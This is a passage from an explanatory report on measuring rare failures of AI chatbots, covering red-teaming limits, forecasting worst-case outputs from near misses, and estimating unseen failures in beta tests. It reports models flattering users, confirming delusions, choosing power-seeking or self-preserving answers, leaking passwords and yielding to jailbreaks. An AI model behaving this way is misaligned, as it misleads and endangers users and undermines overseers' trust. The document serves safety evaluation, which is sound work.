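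The saving was smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes had unequal weights. Ordinary simulation needed about 30 crashes to reach the required precision, while the steered simulation needed about 290. When a few crashes have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate depends heavily on whether those few happen to occur.

### Why chatbots lack the necessary probabilities

Feng and colleagues could calculate weights because they had extensive recordings of ordinary driving, which show how often drivers brake or change lanes in a given situation. The developer of a chatbot can count broad topics in past conversations, including questions about premature babies. But a red-teamer's success may depend on the exact wording of several messages. Calculating a weight would require knowing how likely a user is to write those messages and how likely the red-teamer was to think of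 them, and nobody knows either probability.

The probabilities also change. A jailbreak that almost nobody would have typed on Monday could be common by Friday if someone posts it online.

Researchers can avoid the problem by estimating only how often a given prompt produces a harmful answer. For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the probabilities in real use are known exactly. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many partial answers. They continue more of those that seem to be heading for a harmful ending, and give these less weight in the estimate to compensate. The method does not estimate how often users send that prompt.

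Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, let the input vary but specified its distribution in advance. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested such estimation methods on small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero because it never found an input that produced them. A reader could easily take that estimate as evidence that the model is safe, when the search had only failed to find those inputs.

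Even for ordinary software, testers may have to guess the input distribution. Ray and Thakkar tested their method on 126 benchmark programs that came with no record of how people use them, so they assumed that small numbers were more common than large ones. Their guarantees about failure rates hold only under that assumption.

### What a search can miss

Testers look for harms they can imagine. A team that spends a month trying to extract weapons advice may never notice that a chatbot flatters its users. Recruiting different kinds of people helps, because they can recognise an insult or a dangerous local custom that a team of security experts would miss. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the public red-teaming exercise in NIST's pilot, which enrolled 457 people, and one in Singapore that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The organisers still decide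 what counts as a violation, though, so even a large and varied group can all miss the same harm.

Testers also have little time compared with the public. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, or about 1.7 million a minute. The largest contest described above took a month to produce about as many attempts as ChatGPT gets messages in a minute. Each contest attempt was far more likely to cause a failure than an ordinary message, but ordinary users bring problems, languages and habits that no contest includes.

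When a search finds a failure, the developer may fix only the reported case. If the pharmacist reports that the AI suggested a dangerous dose of paracetamol for a premature baby, a rule about paracetamol will stop that answer but leave the same mistake in place for other drugs. A proper retest would include other drugs, ages and ways of asking.

A good test of a repair repeats the original prompt several times. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when repeated on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single retest has a 50% chance of making the problem look fixed, even if the developer has changed nothing. Five retests reduce that chance to about 3%. Microsoft's red team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can create new risks.

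### When the danger is deliberate misuse

The lack of a failure rate matters less when the concern is an attacker. A billion ordinary conversations might include no serious attempt to get instructions for a chemical weapon, so finding no failures in them would reveal almost nothing about what an expert could extract in a month of trying. For severe, deliberate misuse, a directed search is more informative than any sample of ordinary use because attackers also search for failures on purpose.

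The useful measure is then how much effort an attack takes, because someone who finds a reliable method can share it and repeat it as often as they like, however rare the failure was before. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow from computer security the principle that no system is unbreakable, so defenders try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rough estimate of that effort.

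A real attacker could find the filters harder or easier to break than Anthropic's public testers did. The testers learned at once from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the test, but in normal service it could update them and investigate suspicious users. On the other hand, a real attacker has no one-week deadline and might be much more determined than someone competing for a $20,000 prize.

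### Reading a claim that red-teaming found nothing serious

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) warns that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", and it offers questions to make red-teaming more rigorous. A reviewer who reads that "red-teaming found no serious issues" should first ask what the testers were looking for and what they would have counted as serious, because finding no weapons advice is no evidence about whether the model recommends dangerous drug doses.

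The amount of effort matters just as much. If a team finds nothing in 200 hours, the rule of three excludes only faults that such a team would find more often than about once every 67 hours. The reviewer should also know who the testers were, whether they could see the product's instructions, and whether they attacked the version customers will get.

If testers fail to break a new version, that result means much more when the same testers found several faults in an older or unprotected version. Without such a comparison, a clean result could come from a safe product or a weak team. The reviewer should also ask about faults the developer found and fixed before writing the report, and how thoroughly it retested them.

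A more useful claim would be that six hospital pharmacists spent 200 hours looking for dangerous doses in the release version and found none, after finding four in the previous version. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the new version's remaining dosing errors are harder to find. To estimate how many patients will receive a dangerous answer each year, the hospital would still need a large sample of realistic questions, or good evidence of how often patients ask risky ones.

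## Forecasting failures rarer than any the test has shown

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives the same upper bound on the failure rate however close the system came to failing. Testers can learn more by measuring how close each input came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast the worst failures among up to 1,000 times as many inputs as they had tested.

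### Measuring near misses

Because language models choose their words partly at random, an input that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the ten-thousandth try. The elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that a given input produces a defined bad output on any one try. Suppose one question to the medical assistant produces a dangerous dose once in 100 answers and another does so once in a billion. Both will probably get a safe answer in a single trial, despite their very different elicitation probabilities.

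In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

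Sampling is a slow way to measure a small *p*, since an input that fails once in a million answers has to be run about a million times to produce one failure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence and calculated the model's probability of writing it. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could multiply the probabilities of the words in the sentence. If a sentence has ten words and each has a one in four chance, the sentence has a probability of about one in a million. This method is quick, but it leaves out every harmful answer that uses different words.

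### Drawing the line

The forecast converts *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Riskier inputs score higher. For example, an input with *p* = 10⁻⁶ scores −2.63 and one with *p* = 10⁻⁴ scores −2.22. The score has no upper limit, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a straight line through the scores never predicts a probability above 100%, as a line through the probabilities themselves eventually would.

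Engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, each fixed increase in score makes inputs above that score rarer by the same factor. If one input in 100 scores above −2.63 and one in 1,000 above −2.22, then one in 10,000 should score above about −1.81. The score that one input in *n* exceeds forms a straight line when plotted against log *n*.

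Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel pattern because trying more prompts and keeping the worst resembles optimisation, and language models' errors fall in a similarly regular way with longer training. This intuition does not prove that the pattern holds, so the case for the line depends mainly on whether it fits the data.

The procedure is short. The tester calculates a score for every test input, takes the ten highest, and fits a line to them by least squares. In a test of 1,000 inputs, those ten run from roughly the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level. If *Q* is the score that one input in *n* exceeds, the fitted line is

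log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, rearranging gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. The tester enters the number of inputs expected in deployment and converts the resulting score back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). The paper's final formula has a minus sign in front of *b*, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

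Suppose in a test of the medical assistant, the 1-in-100 input has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 input has *p* = 10⁻⁴. Then −log *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in *n*, to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst of 100,000 inputs therefore has a forecast *p* of e⁻⁴·¹, or about 1.7%. The formula gives the same answer with *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.52. With the misprinted sign, it would give more than 99%.

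### Three kinds of risk

The 1.7% is a forecast of worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs. Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast two other quantities. One is behaviour frequency, the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one input in 2.6 million would produce a dangerous dose at least 10% of the time.

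Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each of *n* inputs gets one answer. If the inputs have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). Aggregate risk can be high even when no single input is very dangerous, as the example shows if the line holds and inputs outside the riskiest 1% never fail:

| Inputs in use | Forecast *p* of the worst input | Chance of at least one dangerous answer |
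|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 74% |

Aggregate risk is usually the more relevant measure for a product whose users each ask their question once. Worst-query risk matters more when someone can keep trying. An attacker who finds the input that elicits the failure 1.7% of the time needs about 60 attempts on average.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each harmful request in a set, estimated how success rates varied between requests, and forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One attack did worse than another on a single attempt but better by 15 attempts, so a ranking based on one attempt can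 mislead. Their forecast covers more attempts at the same requests, while Jones and colleagues' forecast covers more inputs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method mainly on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. The researchers used small groups of prompts as tests and larger groups of 10,000 to 90,000 to stand in for deployment. They measured the prompts' effect on two Claude models and on the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

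For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and read the extremes off that. This log-normal baseline extrapolates from typical inputs, while the Gumbel line uses only the riskiest ones. The table shows the typical size of the errors, converted from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
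| Worst-query risk | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 test inputs) | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse, this rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 47-fold, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than tenfold must have missed by more than 2,000-fold on average. Many of those misses may have been harmless, such as forecasting one in a trillion when the truth was one in a billion. The average error in the probabilities themselves was under two percentage points.

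More test prompts helped a lot. With 100 test prompts and 10,000 in deployment, the line did no better than the baseline. With 1,000 test prompts, its typical error was 19-fold, compared with 107-fold for the baseline.

The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline's in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a release decision, although false alarms also waste time and can delay a useful product. Parulekar and Liu found a similar trade-off when they compared other ways of estimating rare outputs. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could score better than a less biased one.

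Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checking each for a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three for assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the test had. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted the rise 75% of the time. The experiment covered at most 10,000 deployment prompts, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for millions.

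The method also worked for some behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the same model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question under the worst of these prompts. The typical error was about 14%, compared with 32% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

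### When the worst inputs are missing from the test

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from the same pool of machine-written prompts. Even when the assumption holds, a small test can miss a rare kind of input. One in 10,000 of the medical assistant's conversations includes a question about premature babies, so a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, while 100,000 real conversations would include about ten. If the ten highest test scores all come from questions about adults, the line forecasts only the assistant's worst answers about adults.

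Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

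These results differ greatly from the original ones, in which most errors were overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum trace forecasting errors to several causes, which can push the forecast in opposite directions. With ten points, random variation in the test scores tends to push it up. A curve in the true relationship can push it either way, and a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks pushes it down. Real users' messages are probably more varied than prompts written by one model from one set of instructions, which would make such missing inputs more common.

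Forecasts are even less accurate when the deployment prompts differ in kind from the test prompts. In a game where users try to trick a model into revealing a password, Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The squared forecasting error rose about 4.5-fold. Real attackers create this kind of difference by changing their approach when something fails and sharing whatever works, but the attackers that Jones and colleagues simulated did neither.

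Even with representative inputs, ten points are few to forecast from. If the 1-in-1,000 input in the medical example had *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would rise from 1.7% to 6.1%. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it would fall to 0.27%. Fitting all ten scores gives a steadier forecast than this two-point version, but the result still depends heavily on which risky inputs happened to be in the test.

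A good statistical fit can still be misleading. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied how quickly highly toxic answers become rarer as the toxicity score rises. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change this pattern substantially, and the fit passed a standard statistical check. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent effect was about 30 times smaller. The most toxic scores did roughly follow a Gumbel pattern after Zhou put them on a suitable scale, which gives the Gumbel assumption some support. But Zhou measured the toxicity of single answers, not the elicitation probability of inputs.

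The tester must also name the behaviour before measuring it. A line fitted to the probability of dangerous doses cannot reveal that the assistant flatters its users, however many inputs the tester tries. Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen is a separate problem, for which statisticians use methods such as Good–Turing estimation.

### Better measurements and more predictable models

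Several later methods measure elicitation probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting them by how likely the original model was to write them. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers. Unlike the fixed-sentence shortcut, this method counts any answer a grader judges harmful. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside auditor can't use it on most commercial systems.

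In the same measurements, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings of one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who tries one phrasing of each request could therefore miss most of the risk. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case in the other 70%, which stood in for deployment. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the deployment set was little more than twice as large and contained other rewordings of the same requests.

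Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from an unsafe version of the model. They blend it with the original in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. They could identify which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries as well as ordinary sampling could, with up to 30 times fewer answers. They point out that the line Jones and colleagues found may mostly reflect the mix of prompts in a dataset rather than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a developer should not apply the slope from one set of prompts to another.

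Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by searching in stages. For example, a tester could find the worst tenth of some random prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, and take the worst tenth again. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent about the worst one in 1,000 of the original distribution. The researchers used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often prompts would produce extremely long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But an artificial procedure generates the prompts, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

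Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose retraining the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to a straight line, which makes the forecast more accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared forecasting error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tried the training only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

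### Checking forecasts against real use

None of these studies compared a forecast of the worst cases with what happened in a live product. Jones and colleagues used held-out prompts to stand in for deployment, because generating millions or billions of prompts to check a longer forecast would have cost too much. Schwarzer and Niekum used real people's messages, but they too drew the test and deployment sets from one existing collection.

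Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts for GPT-5.4 against real use after release. But they made those forecasts by counting failures in replayed conversations and did not extrapolate to rarer ones, so their results can't show whether a line fitted to near misses would correctly predict a one-in-100-million failure.

A developer could find out by publishing a forecast before release and then measuring elicitation probabilities for a large sample of real messages. Checking the forecast for the worst of a million messages would take 100 million answers, at 100 answers per message. The developer could reduce that number by sampling a few answers to every message and then more answers only to the messages that looked risky, though a message with a 1% elicitation probability would usually produce no failures in ten answers. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing such measurements throughout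 deployment. If the highest elicitation probability started to rise, the developer could act before the first serious failure.

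## Running a beta test and reading its results

A beta test, unlike a forecast from near misses, can reveal failures that nobody has named, because its users bring their own purposes. But it is tiny compared with the release. Suppose a company expects its new assistant to have 100 million conversations a day. It invites 5,000 people to try the assistant for four weeks, and each has ten conversations a week, for a total of 200,000. After release, the public will have that many about every three minutes.

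### Designing the test

Volunteers are the easiest to recruit, but they tend to be enthusiasts who word their requests well and know how to work around a bad answer. A random sample of existing customers gives a better picture of ordinary use. The company can also reserve places for groups that a random sample would barely include, such as people who use a screen reader, and pay people who would never volunteer. It should report results for those groups separately, because they will make up a larger share of the beta than of the public.

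The number of people matters as well as the number of conversations. A failure that occurs at random in one of every 1,000 conversations should appear about 200 times in this beta, however many people take part. But some failures depend on the person. If the assistant doesn't work on an old phone that one person in 2,000 has, a beta with 5,000 people has a 92% chance of including somebody affected. If the same 200,000 conversations came from 500 heavier users, the chance would be only 22%.

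A four-week beta test gives people time to stop playing with the assistant and start relying on it. It also lets the company see what happens as the assistant's memory, which carries details from one conversation into the next, fills up. A longer test would reveal more, but developers rarely want to leave a product unchanged for months. If they change the model in the third week, the company has run two shorter tests and should count the conversations from each separately.

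Participants should mostly be free to use the assistant as they like, since the company wants to learn what they do with it. But few of them will happen to dispute a bill or cancel a subscription in those four weeks, so the company might also ask everyone to try some tasks like these to see whether people can finish them. The results should be counted separately, because they don't measure how often a failure will occur in ordinary use.

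For each conversation, the company should log the model version, settings, tools used and any error messages, as well as the text if the participant agrees. Without these records, engineers may be unable to reproduce a reported failure. The company should also be able to link one person's conversations across the four weeks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and protected users' privacy by having models rate each conversation and summarise common patterns. The researchers could examine each conversation only in isolation, so they often could not tell whether users had acted on Claude's advice.

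Logs are useful only if somebody searches them for the right things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Users need an easy way to report trouble. A short form that attaches the conversation automatically will collect fewer reports than a thumbs-down button, but they will be more useful because few people explain a thumbs-down. Most people who encounter a failure will probably close the window without reporting it. If one in 20 reports it, a failure that happens five times in the beta has a 77% chance of producing no reports at all. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the conversations that nobody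 reported.

Before the beta starts, the company should decide which results would stop the release. For example, it could pause after any confirmed case in which the assistant encouraged someone to hurt themselves, and delay the release if the assistant falsely claims to have finished a task in more than one in 1,000 conversations. Agreeing on such limits is much harder afterwards, when satisfaction scores look good and the launch date is near. The rules should also cover evidence that can't be quantified, such as an experienced tester thinking the assistant's manner is wrong, and everyone should know who can delay the release on that basis and who can overrule them.

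### What a beta shows well

Common failures are the easiest to find. When a fault appears 200 times, engineers have plenty of examples to compare and can often work out what triggers it.

Participants also reveal uses and reactions that nobody planned for. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The red-teamers thanked the chatbot more often than before, and when testing ended they told it "I'll miss you", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional well-being.

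OpenAI had received an earlier warning in 2020, when it offered its language model only to outside developers. One of them ran Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many Replika users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The limited release had revealed the danger about five years before it became a public scandal, but employees disagreed about what to do.

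Confusing design also shows up quickly. Suppose 300 participants press a button marked "share" to save a conversation and accidentally publish it. The assistant's answers may be perfect, so no test of the model would have found the problem.

A beta also tests the whole product at once. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made the model's flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happens in general. Testers who start every conversation afresh cannot see this effect.

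### Estimating what the beta has not shown

When the beta ends, the company sorts the failures it saw into kinds, such as inventing a phone number or replying in the wrong language. Suppose it finds 40 kinds, 12 of which it saw exactly once in 200,000 conversations. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations. Here that is 12 in 200,000, or 0.006%. At 100 million conversations a day, about 6,000 a day would contain a kind of failure that never appeared in the beta.

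This works because any of the 200,000 conversations was equally likely to come last. The last one would have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in none of the others. This is true of 12 conversations, so the last one had a 12 in 200,000 chance of revealing a new kind, and the next one should have about the same chance.

A kind of failure with rate *p* has probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ of being absent from *n* conversations and then appearing in the next. The chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* conversations is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing that by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first expression when *p* is small. Adding these up over all kinds shows that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, estimates the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind. The company doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common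 each one is. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit on the rate of one specific failure that did not appear in the test.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each input corresponds to a caught insect, and the behaviour it produces corresponds to the insect's species. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, in fuzzing runs totalling 8.2 months, and found them reasonably accurate.

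Böhme also treats behaviours that are not failures as species, which helps when a test has found no failures. The basic count would then give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. But a first failure would be a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of seeing a failure.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) also gives formulas that help a tester decide whether to continue. If *f*₁ kinds of failure appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the estimated number of kinds still unseen is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If 12 of the 40 kinds in the beta appeared once and four appeared twice, the estimate is 12²/(2 × 4), or 18 more kinds. Running the beta for another 200,000 conversations should reveal about nine of them and reduce the number of conversations with unseen failures from 6,000 a day to about 3,100. These projections treat the unseen kinds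 as about equally common. Some are probably much rarer than others, so the projections become too optimistic as the tester extends them further.

Twelve is also a small number to estimate from. With four kinds seen twice, a standard 95% interval for the 6,000 conversations runs from about 1,600 to 10,400. Nor does the estimate show how serious the failures would be. They might all be misspelled street names, or a few might be fatal medical advice.

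### When the estimate goes wrong

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every conversation is an independent draw from the same mix as future use, but beta conversations often aren't. Suppose a participant gets a bizarre answer and repeats the question five times to show friends. The company then sees that kind of failure six times, so it is no longer one of the 12 kinds seen exactly once. The estimate falls, although nobody has learned anything about the failures still unseen.

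Testers also learn as they go. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines this problem in fuzzers that use earlier results to choose new inputs. Their chance of finding a particular error rises over time, and the paper calls this adaptive bias. Beta participants who read about one another's discoveries on a forum may behave similarly.

A single conversation can contain several new kinds of failure, which makes the estimate too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program that enters a rarely used section on its hundredth run. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, this cut the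 typical error to a fifth of its previous size. If four of the 12 kinds in the beta came from one conversation and the others from eight separate ones, the company should count nine conversations instead of 12 kinds, which lowers the estimate to 4,500 conversations a day.

The estimate also depends on how the company defines a kind of failure. If it counts all wrong drug doses as one kind, it may have seen that kind 30 times. If it counts each drug separately, many of those 30 failures may be the only example of their kind, and the estimate rises. The company should choose its definitions before looking at the results, then also try broader and narrower ones.

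Most importantly, the estimate covers only failures that graders recognise. Böhme makes the same point about software, where a fuzzer may trigger a security flaw that its checking program can't detect. If nobody in the beta considers flattery a failure, 10,000 flattering answers add nothing to the estimate.

### Situations with too few examples

Seeing a situation once is often not enough to judge how well a system handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing idea to situations that appear in the data fewer than *τ* times, where the developer chooses *τ*. Blind-spot mass is the share of real use that these situations make up. With *τ* = 1, it includes only situations absent from the data.

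If the blind-spot mass is *B*, overall accuracy is (1 − *B*) times the accuracy in well-covered situations plus *B* times the accuracy elsewhere. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time in well-covered situations but only 80% elsewhere. If *B* is 30%, overall accuracy is 93.3%. The developer can measure the 99% figure well but will have little evidence about the 80% figure.

Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of real use fell into situations with fewer than five examples, both for wearable devices that recognise people's movements and for 275 hospital admissions. They take the match as evidence that large blind spots are a general property of machine learning. Two small datasets are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the figure also depends on how finely the researchers divide up the situations. In one dataset, adding the device's tilt and the intensity of movement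 turned 14 situations into 78 and increased the blind-spot mass. Grouping the same 275 admissions under ten broad diagnoses would give a much lower figure.

Although the paper presents the measure as a Good–Turing method, its experiments used the observed frequencies directly, so they gave zero probability to situations that never appeared. The measure is still useful for deciding what to test next. For example, the company could list every kind of task that came up fewer than five times in its beta, start with those where a mistake would do the most harm, and recruit people who need help with them.

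### What a beta cannot reveal

Some failures are too rare for any beta of practical size. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 2% chance of appearing in the company's beta, but will happen about ten times a day after release. Good–Turing can suggest that such failures exist, but it can't identify them.

The participants may also not include the people most at risk. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot that validated distorted beliefs. At one large medical centre, 61% of these patients were having their first episode. People who have never had psychosis usually don't know they are vulnerable to it, so the company couldn't identify them, either to recruit or to exclude them, by asking about their medical history. Many companies also restrict trials to adults but release products that teenagers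 use.

Attackers have good reason to wait until after release. A criminal who finds a way to make the assistant reveal other people's data would gain little by using it on 5,000 testers, and might alert the company in time to fix the problem. After release, the same method works on millions of accounts. Red-teamers hired before release may not find the method.

Harm can also take longer to develop than the beta lasts. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. A four-week test that began when he first used it would probably have recorded only schoolwork. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

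Studies of long-term use are slow and hard to interpret. In a study reported in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean that heavy use harms people, or that people who are already lonely or unwell use ChatGPT more.

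Users sometimes enjoy a harmful conversation or don't notice the harm, so beta participants may never report it. In the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily, and the company's beta would have about 150 in total. When Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

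Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice, often because those users said they regretted it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its beta test by those three measures would choose the more harmful model.

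Some effects appear only when very many people use a product. If 20 beta participants ask for help with a job application, each might be delighted with their own letter, and an employer won't notice that the letters sound alike. But if half of all applicants use the same help, the letters become useless for choosing between them. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which writing with AI made people's work more similar.

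Finally, a beta doesn't test changes made after it ends. In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, so even a flawless beta of the original version would have been poor evidence about the fifth update. New instructions or a server fault can also change a model's answers, as happened with Claude in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

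When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, good results from users had outweighed a correct warning. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later concluded that the update's combined changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

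Engineers produced many versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They A/B tested these on a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version known inside the company as HH clearly won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said that it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had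 developed one in 2022. Managers gave HH's good numbers more weight than a few colleagues' unease.

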